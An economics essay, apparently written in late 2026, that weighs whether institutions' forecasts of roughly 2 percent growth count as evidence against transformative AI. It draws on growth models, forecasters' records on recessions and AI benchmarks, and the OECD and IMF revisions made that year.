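The main argument is that double-digit growth requires five assumptions to be true at once. The first is that automation is fast and reaches the whole economy. AI that writes excellent software will not raise output much in hospitals and on building sites that hardly use it.

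The argument about elasticity also applies to consumers. Explosive growth requires them to keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates, because GDP growth is roughly an average of growth in each part of the economy, weighted by spending. Suppose the automated part grows by 30 percent a year and everything else by 1 percent. If the automated part receives half of all spending, GDP grows by 15.5 percent. If its products become so cheap that it receives only a tenth, GDP grows by 3.9 percent. Moll and Imas expect spending to shift towards goods and services that AI cannot fully produce, such as messy jobs, services that people value because another person provides them, and anything that needs scarce physical inputs.

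The third assumption is that someone buys the output and firms invest to produce it. When automation replaces wages, whoever owns the machines receives the income instead and can spend or invest it. The writer Martin Ford, quoted in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, therefore oversimplifies when he predicts that an economy built on mass markets must decline once automation deprives its customers of their wages. *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, identifies a subtler problem. Automation on a very large scale would raise the share of output that goes to investment and shrink the share that goes to consumers. AI innovation might then lose the consumer market that was supposed to pay for it.

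Double-digit growth also requires that AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy too much of the economy's output. Finally, it requires AI to automate research and development so thoroughly that technology advances explosively.

The five assumptions are not independent, so the chance that all of them hold is higher than multiplying their individual chances would suggest. For example, AI that could automate most of the economy within a few years would very probably be able to automate a lot of research too. If each assumption had a 70 percent chance, multiplying would give only 17 percent for all five. It is also unclear whether explosive growth requires all five. Moll and Imas accept that a standard textbook model can produce explosive growth just because machines replace workers, and some models reach very fast growth with no general acceleration in technology.

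Their position falls between those of the institutions and the heads of AI companies. An economy would be about 44 percent larger after fifteen years of 4.5 percent growth than after fifteen at 2 percent. The usual arguments against explosive growth can therefore explain why an economist who expects highly capable AI would forecast 5 percent instead of 30, but an institution's forecast of 2 percent needs some further reason, such as doubts about the AI, an expectation of even slower adoption, or a forecasting method that leaves out AI's future progress.

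### Models in which growth does explode

In Korinek and Suh's model, AI takes over tasks in order of complexity until none are left for people. The assumption that no task stays out of reach is behind their 18 percent growth rate. As long as some essential work needs people, extra machines bring smaller and smaller gains, because there are too few people to work alongside them. Once machines can do everything, they no longer run short of human partners, and output grows in proportion to the number of machines:

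growth = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − depreciation

This equation also shows why full automation does not guarantee explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti assume that the present economy invests 20 percent of its output, produces 0.4 units of output a year for each unit of capital, and loses 5 percent of its capital a year to wear. A fully automated economy with those figures would grow by 0.20 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3 percent a year. To grow by 18 percent, it would have to invest 57.5 percent of its output or have machines almost three times as productive for their cost. Machines that could do any job might well be that productive, since each would save a worker's wages as well as replace older equipment. But explosive growth depends on their being that productive, and on people being willing to invest on a very large scale.

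GATE, Epoch AI's model, reaches fast growth well before full automation. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho 2025) reports that growth in the model can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires AI to do roughly 50 to 70 percent. The model does include bottlenecks, since its default setting implies an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.6. At that elasticity, Jones and Tonetti's formula implies that making 30 percent of the economy free to produce raises output by 73 percent. This adds less than 6 percent a year if the gain takes ten years to arrive, and 20 percent a year if it takes three.

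GATE's rapid growth comes mainly from its assumptions about speed. Investors in the model foresee the value of automated labour and invest heavily in computing power, which makes it possible to add AI workers far faster than any country could add human ones. In the default run, the recommended AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, compared with the $500 billion that companies had promised for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. Growth in 2027 is 23 percent, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely.

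A more cautious version of the model includes three obstacles: AI developers capture only part of the value they create, investors are unsure how much work AI will ever be able to do, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. With all three in place, growth was 12 percent when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, and it still became explosive around full automation. This is a good answer to the claim that one or two realistic obstacles would rule out explosive growth. But the model still has no explicit delay while businesses learn to use AI, and it doesn't treat robotics as a separate problem, which are two of the obstacles that sceptical economists stress most. Potlogea and Ho conclude only that high confidence is unjustified on either side.

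A third route to explosive growth is automated research. In most modern growth models, new ideas get harder to find, so a constant research effort brings slower and slower progress. Growth continues because the number of researchers keeps rising. If AI does the research, better technology can supply more and better researchers, which may speed up progress further. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) include this feedback loop in a model of the whole economy, where AI is one of several sectors and advances in one sector help the others. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), explosive growth is possible in such a model even with bottlenecks, if automation advances fast enough.

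It may seem odd that growth can explode while some essential tasks still need people. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, shows how this can happen within AI research. In his model, there is a ceiling on how much research a fixed number of people can support, however much AI labour they have. If h is the share of research tasks that only people can do, the ceiling is proportional to

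h^(−1/(1−e))

He sets e to 0.61. Halving the human share then raises the ceiling almost sixfold, because people concentrate on fewer tasks and each of those tasks was holding back everything else. If the human share keeps halving quickly enough, the ceiling rises fast enough that progress can keep accelerating, even though the share never reaches zero.

A higher ceiling is useful only if there is enough AI labour to reach it. Tadepalli therefore requires two rates of return to exceed 1. Each doubling of cumulative research effort must more than double both the ceiling and the AI labour that a fixed stock of computers can supply. From recent data, he estimates returns of 3.45 for the ceiling and 1.07 for AI labour, though the AI labour figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.45 to 2.52. Progress in AI became self-sustaining in 49 percent of his simulations.

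That is a striking result, but it concerns AI software, not GDP. The model also leaves out AI researchers' need for computing power for training and experiments, which could slow them down. Even if AI improved itself very quickly, the rest of the economy would still face bottlenecks in building, buying and using what it made possible.

### How the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario reaches 15 percent

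Korinek and colleagues give three scenarios for AI's effect on GDP, without attaching probabilities to them. By 2030, AI has raised GDP by 1.6 percent in the modest scenario, 8.3 percent in the substantial one and 32 percent in the extreme one, in which GDP is growing by 15 percent a year by then. Anton Korinek's work with Suh is among the most cited models of explosive growth, while the main argument against such growth is based on weak links and comes from his coauthor Charles Jones.

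The extreme result depends on assuming that AI goes from its present role to performing almost half of today's cognitive work within about four years. The elasticity is 0.5, so tasks do limit one another. Robots make no rapid progress, and AI's help with research adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity. Growth reaches 15 percent by 2030 partly because nearly all the gain comes after 2027.

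This shows that growth could briefly reach double digits without a self-improving AI, human-level robots or full automation, if a large one-off gain came quickly. A gain of 32 percent over three years would average almost 10 percent a year. But the scenario ends in 2030 and does not show that such growth would last. If nothing followed the gain, growth would return to normal. Korinek and colleagues note that their model cannot produce a sustained explosion because it leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. Their estimate of AI's effect through innovation is therefore probably too low.

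Even in the extreme scenario, the institutions would have to foresee the boom unusually early to include it in a 2026 forecast. The three scenarios would be almost identical until 2028, so an economist who looked only at current output would have little reason to choose one over another.

None of these models has a track record at such growth rates. AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely. Explosive growth is science fiction* quotes the economist Matt Clancy, who points out that a decade of 20 percent growth would equal about 90 years of ordinary progress. Clancy doubts that economists' models can be extrapolated so far beyond experience. His doubt applies equally to GATE's 23 percent and to a calculation in which making half of the economy's work free has little effect.

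### Whether half a point a year is too little

Cunningham finds the low forecasts hard to reconcile with human-level AI arriving within twenty years. If AI adds half a percentage point to growth each year over that period, output ends up only about 10 percent higher than it would have been without AI. Anyone who expects both must therefore believe that machines able to do what people do would raise output by only that much.

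The arithmetic is right, since 1.005 to the power of 20 is about 1.105. Bottlenecks can keep the gain this small only under fairly extreme conditions. With an elasticity of 0.2, the formula gives a gain of 10.7 percent if a third of the economy's work becomes free. If half becomes free, the elasticity has to be about 0.13, less than half of Jones and Tonetti's baseline of 0.3. In both calculations, the displaced workers stay idle. If they moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive as the people already doing them, making half of all work free would at least double output, even if no task could substitute for another.

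A forecaster can answer the objection by pointing to timing. If human-level AI arrives in year fifteen of a twenty-year forecast, the total includes only five years of its effects, and firms may have barely begun to reorganise. She can also deny that such AI will arrive within the period. Both replies are reasonable, but they make her forecast depend mainly on when AI arrives or how quickly firms adopt it, rather than on bottlenecks.

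The objection has less force against Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, than it may appear. Her half a point covers one decade, not two, and she expects the productivity gain to come after the present investment boom. Cunningham's calculation works best against someone who extends that rate to the 2040s while accepting that AI will soon match people at most work. Moll and Imas accept something close to that view of AI, but they suggest growth two or three points above the usual rate. An extra 2.5 points sustained for twenty years would make output more than 60 percent higher than it would be at 2 percent growth, so the objection does not apply to them.

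### Doubts about growth and doubts about AI

Nearly all of these arguments are about what would happen after highly capable AI arrived. Jones asks what would follow if machines could do every task a person can. Moll and Imas believe that capabilities will keep advancing rapidly. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* begins its account of the dispute with the question of which work AI can do, which the bottleneck arguments leave open.

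There are two partial exceptions. The first is that AI research has its own bottlenecks, including human judgement and computing power, which could delay the arrival of highly capable AI as well as its economic effects. Tadepalli's model of these bottlenecks leaves the outcome close to even. The second is that investors may stop paying for larger AI systems if consumer markets shrink or profits disappoint, which could slow the technology itself. Neither point supports great confidence that highly capable AI is far away.

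The arguments are harder to apply to transformative AI in the strict sense, because its benchmark, the Industrial Revolution, did not involve explosive growth. Britain's output grew more slowly then than many rich countries' output does today, yet how people worked and lived changed enormously. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, workers' share of national income falls from 60 to 45 percent by 2030 and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Many people would call that transformative even if growth never came near 30 percent.

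Bottlenecks may also delay AI's benefits more than its dangers. Jones points out that when production depends on every link in a chain, damage to a single link can greatly reduce output. An AI with superhuman programming skills could help someone attack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before it made ordinary businesses much more productive.

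## How official forecasters have done when trends broke

Institutions have long records of forecasts made before recessions, booms and lasting changes in productivity. We can use these records to roughly estimate P(F|T), the probability that institutions would forecast ordinary growth if transformative AI were near.

### Recessions

*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compared growth forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. It defined a recession as a calendar year in which a country's output fell, and counted 153 of them, about 12 percent of country-years. In April of the year before, the average private forecast predicted only 5 of the 153 recessions, and the IMF predicted 6. Forecasts made at that point typically put growth in the recession year at about 3 percent.

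All five early predictions by private forecasters were for recessions in 2008 or later. Greece was in recession every year from 2008 to 2013, so some of the five may only have been predictions that an existing slump would continue.

False alarms were also rare. We can use the counts of both kinds of error to calculate how much a forecast of growth should have reassured a reader. The table does this for the private forecasts. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a growth forecast before a recession year divided by the chance of one before any other year.

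| When forecasters made the forecast | Recessions they missed | Likelihood ratio | Chance of recession, given a forecast of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 97% | 0.97 | 11.4% |
| October of the year before | 91% | 0.92 | 10.9% |
| April of the same year | 45% | 0.46 | 5.8% |
| October of the same year | 23% | 0.24 | 3.0% |

The chance of a recession in a given country and year was 11.7 percent, and a growth forecast made in April of the year before lowered it by only 0.3 points. These early forecasts were right about whether there would be a recession 88.1 percent of the time, but predicting growth for every country in every year would have been right 88.3 percent of the time. A forecaster can therefore have an accurate record even though her forecasts contain almost no information about when the trend will break.

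Other records are similar. BNN Bloomberg (2019) reports that the IMF had projected fewer than a quarter of downturns even by the spring of the year they occurred. It also quotes the analyst Brigden, who found that since 1988 the IMF had never forecast a recession in a developed economy more than a few months ahead. Morningstar's *Can Economists Help Investors Avoid Recessions?* reports that economists raised only two false alarms about US recessions, in 1988 and 2022, but that their correct calls usually came after the recession had started.

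An and colleagues offer three explanations. Forecasters may lack the information or the models to see a recession coming. They may see it but keep quiet, because a false alarm would hurt them more than a correct call would help them. Or they may change their minds too slowly. The explanations differ in what they imply about forecasters' private beliefs, but P(F|T) concerns the published forecast, which stays near its usual level in all three cases.

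A defender of the informed-disbelief reading could point out that recessions often follow sudden shocks, while transformative AI would have a long and very public build-up. This is a good reason to expect somewhat better warning of it. But when An and colleagues excluded recessions that followed currency or debt crises, the results hardly changed. Forecasters also had many past recessions to learn from, but no past AI transformation.

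### Booms and changes in productivity

Forecasters missed booms as well as recessions, so optimism doesn't explain their errors. An and colleagues defined a boom as a year in which a country's growth was more than one standard deviation above its own average. Forecasts for those years also started close to the usual rate, and by December of the boom year they were still about 1.5 percentage points too low. Forecasters therefore tend to stay too close to the trend, which makes them too hopeful before a recession and too cautious before a boom.

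They also revised their forecasts in predictable steps. When the average private forecast for a year rose or fell by one point over six months, it tended to move another 0.35 points in the same direction over the next six. An efficient forecaster would have made the whole change at once. An and colleagues quote the economist William Nordhaus, who thought that "we break the good or bad news to ourselves slowly".

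In the American boom of the late 1990s, information technology was spreading through business, and labour productivity growth rose from about 1.5 percent a year before 1995 to nearly 3 percent. In January 1997, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) still projected economic growth of a little over 2 percent a year, but growth exceeded 4 percent in every year from 1997 through 2000. In January 2001, the CBO projected growth of about 3 percent a year for the coming decade. Growth averaged less than 2 percent over that decade, partly because of the financial crisis. The productivity boom had faded by the mid-2000s, and the CBO spent years lowering its estimates of what the economy could produce.

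Britain's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, made the opposite mistake from the one the CBO made in 1997. British productivity almost stopped growing after the 2008 crisis. For most of the 2010s, the Office kept forecasting that growth would return to something like its old rate within a few years, but it didn't. The Office cut its forecast sharply in 2017 and again in 2025.

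These cases are closer to transformative AI than recessions are, because they involve lasting changes in productivity, and one of them came from a new technology. American forecasters took several years to accept a rise of about 1.5 points that had already begun. If AI began to raise growth in 2028, official baselines for the 2030s might still look ordinary well after that.

### Solar power

The International Energy Agency, which advises governments, repeatedly underestimated the growth of solar power. For many years, the main scenario in each edition of its outlook showed the world continuing to add solar panels at about that year's rate. Actual additions kept rising, so each new edition started from a higher rate, but again showed it staying roughly flat.

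The agency replies that its scenarios are not forecasts. Its main scenario shows what would follow from policies that governments have already adopted or announced, and governments kept adopting stronger ones. This is a reasonable defence of the agency's staff, but it also means nobody should have treated the scenario as evidence that solar power would stop accelerating. The same applies to an IMF baseline that assumes unchanged policies and a moderating AI boom.

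Critics also picked solar power because the forecasting error was so large. Forecasters have overestimated other clean technologies. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large forecasting study from 2022, the median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The median expert also expected machines to remove sixty times as much carbon dioxide from the air that year as they did. A fair estimate of how often institutions miss a technological break has to include the technologies that disappointed.

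### The record in favour of trend forecasts

Most predicted breaks in trend never happen. In 1904, the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the growth of coal mining. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes his later prediction that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1997, the *Wired* article *The Long Boom* suggested that the world economy might come to double every dozen years, which requires growth of about 6 percent a year. World growth has since averaged between 3 and 4 percent. Many people in the late 1990s believed that computers had created a "new economy" free of the old limits. Productivity had accelerated, but the acceleration did not last as long as they expected.

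In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (2014), the economists Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers found that a country's growth in one decade is a poor guide to its growth in the next, and that very fast growth usually falls back towards the world average. They criticised official forecasts for expecting China and India to keep growing at their recent pace, and argued that forecasters should have predicted growth closer to the long-run average.

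The leading economy's own history is even steadier. According to The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, trend growth of income per person in the world's most advanced economy has never exceeded 3 percent a year. Steam engines, electricity, computers and the internet all came and went without breaking that limit. If we count about twenty decades since the 1820s, a simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance of a first break in the next decade at

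(0 + 1) / (20 + 2) ≈ 4.5%

and 3 percent growth is a far lower bar than 30. But the answer depends on where the count begins. As The Gradient acknowledges, there was a time when growth was close to zero, so over a few thousand years the leading economies have broken with their past at least once, and by a very large factor.

This history is a good reason to start with a low probability of explosive growth, but not to lower that probability again after reading the institutions' forecasts. If a forecaster predicts 2 percent growth because growth has always been about 2 percent, a reader who already knows the history learns nothing new from her forecast.

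### Forecasts of AI progress

To predict an AI transformation, institutions would also have to foresee progress in AI, and people who specialise in such forecasts have mostly underestimated it. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about AI benchmarks, standard tests of what AI systems can do. The table, based on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, shows the probabilities they gave in 2022 to results that AI systems later achieved.

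| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same fast trend drove all four results, so they are closer to one surprise than four. Even when a good forecaster gives an outcome a 10 percent chance, it will sometimes happen. But the same error appeared again in forecasts made after the models had improved.

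In late 2025, the experts on the LEAP panel predicted that the best AI system would solve 14 percent of the problems on a hard programming benchmark in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. That was five problems out of fifteen, so luck may have helped, but the experts had expected it to take about five years. In spring 2026, LEAP asked how long the software tasks that AI could complete 80 percent of the time would be by the end of the year, measured by the time they take a skilled person. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that a model from Anthropic reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

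The largest errors were in mathematics. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, until about 2054. OpenAI released a solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Two months later, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). A week earlier, forecasters had still expected that proof in 2035, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

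LEAP's experts and superforecasters did better than the researchers, giving AI about a 20 percent chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. The question's resolution rules may also have lowered their forecasts. Dan Mayland points out in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that a solution counts only after the institute that awards the prizes recognises it, at least two years after publication. He gave 2 percent for 2027, largely because of this rule, and 40 percent for 2030.

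People who expected fast progress did better on capabilities. The website AI Digest surveyed 421 forecasters about AI progress in 2025, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 percent, and the actual best was 40.7 percent, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. They were also close on most other benchmarks, but they underestimated progress in cybersecurity and slightly overestimated it on one set of programming tasks. Forecasters with the shortest timelines were no more accurate than the rest.

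Some predictions have overestimated the speed of progress. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent within about three years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), a review by the scenario's own creators, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75 percent. Predictions about self-driving cars have been much worse. The Gradient cites a review of 31 predictions by industry insiders since 1960, in which all 27 that had come due were wrong.

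### Whether skill at forecasting AI carries over to growth

The people who forecast AI's abilities most accurately may still be wrong about its economic effects. Todd's forecasts of AI's abilities were too low but better than most. He also expected the economy to carry on much as normal for a while, as did most other forecasters, and so far they have been right. Forecasters who stayed close to the trend predicted employment and GDP well, but over the same period they predicted AI's progress in mathematics and programming badly.

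AI companies' revenue is an intermediate case, since customers pay only for what they find useful. The AI Digest's forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Superforecasters later predicted $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that the two had already passed $100 billion by July. So even people who expected rapid technical progress underestimated how quickly businesses would buy the technology. But $100 billion is about a third of one percent of American GDP, so revenue of that size can grow very fast without visibly affecting national growth.

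The same AI Digest group overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. They expected 2 percent, but only about 0.6 percent did. Epoch AI concludes that they were mostly right about benchmarks but had mixed results on AI's wider effects. One likely reason is that benchmarks have a clean series of past scores to extrapolate, while social effects depend on many people's decisions.

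Mayland thinks AI's capabilities are growing faster than they are being put to use, and compares them to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. He expected driverless cars to provide 2.2 percent of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, because each city has its own rules and the cars have to be built. The median expert forecast was 7.3 percent. A forecaster who thinks this way could be badly wrong about the next AI model and still be right about economic growth.

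The tournament tests more directly whether accuracy carries over, though for a different long-run question. Participants who were more accurate on questions resolved by 2025 did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-term risks, including the risk from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore sees little evidence so far about whose long-term views to trust. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend.

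Extrapolating past trends predicts GDP growth of about 2 percent and continued rapid improvement in AI's abilities. If very capable AI would cause explosive growth, the two trends can't both continue indefinitely, and someone who trusts trends has to decide which would break first. Arguments that bottlenecks would limit growth are attempts to show that neither trend has to break.

### An estimate of P(F|T)

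The IMF's October 2026 forecast for 2027 corresponds to the second row of the recession table, where forecasters missed 91 percent of the breaks. They would be unlikely to do better for 2028 or 2029, which are further away. If institutions are as slow to predict an AI boom as they are to predict a recession, P(F|T) is at least 0.9.

The record of AI forecasts gives a slightly lower figure. The earlier three-step example assumed a 70 percent chance that an institution's staff would find the case for transformative AI convincing once they had examined it. That now looks generous, because experts in the tournament gave an average probability of only about 25 percent to the AI results that occurred. If we use 25 percent for that step and leave the other two unchanged, the chance of an explosive forecast is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.9, or 18 percent, and P(F|T) is 0.82. The comparison is loose, because the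 probability a person gives to an outcome is not the same as the chance of convincing her. The calculation also assumes, optimistically, that institutions would nearly always publish what they believed.

Both estimates are well above the 0.50 used in the informed-disbelief example. With P(F|not T) at 0.98, as before, a P(F|T) between 0.8 and 0.95 would lower a starting probability of 30 percent to between 26 and 29 percent.

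None of the breaks behind these numbers was nearly as large as explosive growth. In the recessions that forecasters missed, their forecasts from April of the year before were about 6 points too high on average. The American productivity boom added perhaps 1.5 points a year, and solar power is a single industry. Growth of 30 percent would be about 28 points above the institutions' forecasts for the United States. A change that large would probably have earlier and more obvious signs, such as enormous investment and sudden shortages of power and equipment. Economists who would miss a mild boom might notice these signs, which would lower P(F|T).

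A wrong forecast of 30 percent growth would be far more embarrassing than a wrong forecast of a recession, and An and colleagues suspect that even the risk of wrongly predicting a recession may keep forecasters quiet. They also say that standard economic models may be unable to generate large swings away from a steady state, and such models would help even less with a change on this scale. The institutions could, however, give a warning without predicting 30 percent. A baseline forecast of 6 percent growth for the United States would already be a dramatic break with their usual forecasts, though the record of the late 1990s suggests that they would be slow to publish even that.

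## Observations that would tell the two readings apart

Past records only suggest how institutions would behave if transformative AI were near. Direct tests would be better, but they have to separate the question of why forecasters leave out explosive growth from the question of whether it will happen. Forecasters' private opinions can't show what the economy will do, and growth statistics can't show why they made their forecasts. If American growth is 2 percent in 2033, the institutions will have been right, but perhaps only because they would have forecast 2 percent in any case. If it is 20 percent, their economists may have considered that possibility carefully and still got it wrong.

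### Tests of the forecasters

Informed disbelief can mean doubting that highly capable AI is coming or doubting that it would raise growth much. An economist who doubts only the effect on growth has no reason to change her forecast when AI improves, so her behavior looks the same as that of someone following a convention. This makes several of the tests less conclusive.

| Observation | What informed disbelief predicts | What convention predicts | Where it stands in December 2026 | Does it discriminate? |
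|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's abilities improve a lot | Longer-run forecasts rise if economists had doubted the AI, but not if they had doubted its effect on growth | Forecasts follow recent data, then return to trend | Near-term forecasts are up by tenths of a point and still slope down | Partly |
| Forecasters revise after news | Each revision takes in all the news | Revisions continue in the same direction | Private forecasts drift, but institutions' response to AI is unclear | Partly |
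| An institution models the automation of half of cognitive work | Growth stays modest, or is fast but the institution calls the case unlikely | Growth is fast, and the baseline ignores it without explanation | Workshop discussions and illustrative paths | Yes |
| Staff give private probabilities | Almost no chance of explosive growth | Sometimes a substantial chance | Surveys have mainly covered outside experts | Yes, better than any other test |
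| Some respondents see no chart of past growth | Answers barely change | Answers are higher and more varied | In the main survey, everyone saw the chart | Yes, for surveys |

### Whether forecasts moved in late 2026

The autumn of 2026 provided a test of the first kind. The Navier–Stokes solution came in September, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on 6 October (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, October 2026), and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

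In the slow scenario that Karger and colleagues wrote for the end of 2030, AI systems "rarely produce novel and feasible solutions to difficult problems", and human-run laboratories still make nearly all scientific breakthroughs. These results show that mathematics had already passed that point four years early, and its pace already resembles that of research in the rapid scenario. But the rapid scenario also includes technologies that a mathematical proof does not provide, such as materials that revolutionise energy storage, bespoke cancer cures, and household robots that fix plumbing and wash dishes.

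Software is further along than robotics but short of the rapid scenario. The AI evaluator METR measures the length of tasks that models complete half the time, based on how long those tasks take skilled humans. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on its newer tasks. That is well past the day-long freelance jobs in the slow scenario. At that pace, models would reach 40 hours, the moderate scenario's five working days, in about two months, and 2,000 hours, a working year, in autumn 2028. But the moderate scenario requires models to handle nearly all five-day jobs, which is much more than succeeding half the time. METR's 27-hour figure is also for tasks with checkable answers, which many freelance jobs don't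 have.

An economist who had expected slow progress therefore had good reason to change her mind during 2026, but the IMF's forecasts changed little. In January the IMF raised its forecast of American growth in 2026 from 2.1 to 2.4 percent (Industrial Distribution, *IMF Upgrades Outlook for Surprisingly Resilient World Economy*, 2026). By April it had lowered the forecast to 2.3 percent, and it kept that figure in the summer (Investment Executive, *IMF expects world economy to grow a sluggish 3% this year*, 2026). In October it kept the figure again and forecast 2.3 percent for 2027 as well, 0.2 points more than in April (Prokerala, *IMF sees US growth at 2.3 pc through 2027*).

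The October outlook isn't a fair test, though, because the IMF took its exchange rates from a period that ended on 28 August, so its staff had probably done much of the work before the Navier–Stokes result. The OECD published its outlook on 4 December, after the Riemann proof. It forecast American growth of 2.5 percent in 2026, 2.4 percent in 2027 and 2.2 percent in 2028 (冯, 2026, *经合组织：美联储本月加息25个基点*), up from its forecasts earlier in the year of 2.0 percent for 2026 and 1.8 percent for 2027.

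An increase of half a point or more is large for these forecasts. The IMF cut its forecast of world growth by only 0.3 points between January and July, even though a war had closed the Strait of Hormuz and the IMF in July put the year's rise in oil prices at nearly 32 percent. So the OECD's forecasts did move, partly because of AI. 冯 reports that the OECD expects American output to keep growing strongly despite slower hiring, because productivity keeps improving and AI-related investment is still booming. But these changes in spending and output had already shown up in the data. The forecasts also still fall each year, as they would if economists were guiding them back to trend.

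The OECD's separate estimate of what AI could add is more revealing. According to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026), the OECD thinks AI could raise yearly productivity growth by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points if businesses use it more widely and intensively. OECD researchers' earlier estimate for American TFP was 0.25 to 0.6 points. The two ranges may not measure quite the same thing, but they are nearly identical even though AI started solving famous mathematical problems between the two estimates. The new range starts from current levels of adoption, so an improvement in AI's abilities can affect it only after businesses respond. This supports the convention reading of that range. The OECD itself says AI could raise growth by more than it currently projects.

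An economist who doubts AI's economic effects has good reason to leave her forecast unchanged. She never denied that AI would become very capable, and the truth of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't raise anyone's output. The lack of a larger revision is therefore evidence mainly against the idea that institutions forecast ordinary growth because they doubt AI's capabilities. If that were the main reason, the events of 2026 should have changed their longer-run forecasts much more.

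### How economists test the response to news

Forecasters who respond fully to news leave no predictable pattern in their later errors. Let F0 be an old forecast, F1 the new one, and X the forecast that would make full use of the latest news. If a forecaster moves only a fraction w of the way from F0 to X, then

F1 = F0 + w × (X − F0)

Her revision is w × (X − F0), and her remaining error is, on average, (1 − w) × (X − F0). Dividing the second by the first gives

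average remaining error = [(1 − w) / w] × revision

Researchers can estimate the fraction in square brackets by comparing errors with revisions across many forecasts. It is zero if forecasters respond fully to news, positive if they respond too little, and negative if they overreact. The economists Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko popularised this test. Nordhaus had earlier proposed a version that compares revisions with later revisions, so researchers can use it before they know the outcome. If no more news arrives, a forecaster's next revision will be 1 − w times the last one.

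In An and colleagues' study of recessions, each revision to the average private forecast tended to be followed by another 0.35 times as large, which is an estimate of the second kind. In this simple model, that makes w 0.65, so forecasters take in about two thirds of the news at first. The fraction in the first test would then be 0.35 / 0.65, or about 0.54.

If the OECD were equally slow to revise its forecasts, its increase of 0.6 points for 2027 would eventually grow to 0.6 / 0.65, or about 0.9 points, which would put the forecast near 2.7 percent. Slow revision could therefore hide a few tenths of a point of growth, but it can't explain why a forecaster who expected 30 percent growth would publish 2.4 percent.

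The estimate describes averages of private forecasts. An average can adjust slowly even when every forecaster responds promptly and sensibly to the news they see, because each may see a different part of it and the news takes time to spread. The estimate also combines responses to many kinds of news, such as oil prices, elections and banking crises, and forecasters could respond well to those and still ignore AI.

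A more specific test would follow one forecast, such as American growth in 2030, through successive rounds. If forecasters use all the news and are equally likely to revise up or down, the chance of five increases in a row is 1 in 32. A run like that, alongside steady progress in AI, would suggest that institutions were adjusting too slowly. If the forecast stayed flat while AI changed, the test would not tell the two readings apart, since either a convention or a firm belief in bottlenecks could keep it flat.

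### Asking institutions about rapid automation

An institution could show what it thinks about AI's economic effects by publishing a growth forecast that assumes highly capable AI. Korinek and colleagues have put online the model behind their extreme scenario, in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. IMF or Federal Reserve staff could use it with their own assumptions about how widely firms would adopt the AI and how much it would raise productivity on each task.

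If an institution's economists got 4 percent growth from this exercise, the result would be strong evidence that they doubt AI's economic effects. If they got 15 percent, something else would have to explain their ordinary baseline. They might think that so much automation by 2030 is very unlikely, which would also be informed disbelief. If they gave it a substantial probability and kept the same baseline, the convention reading would be right about that forecast.

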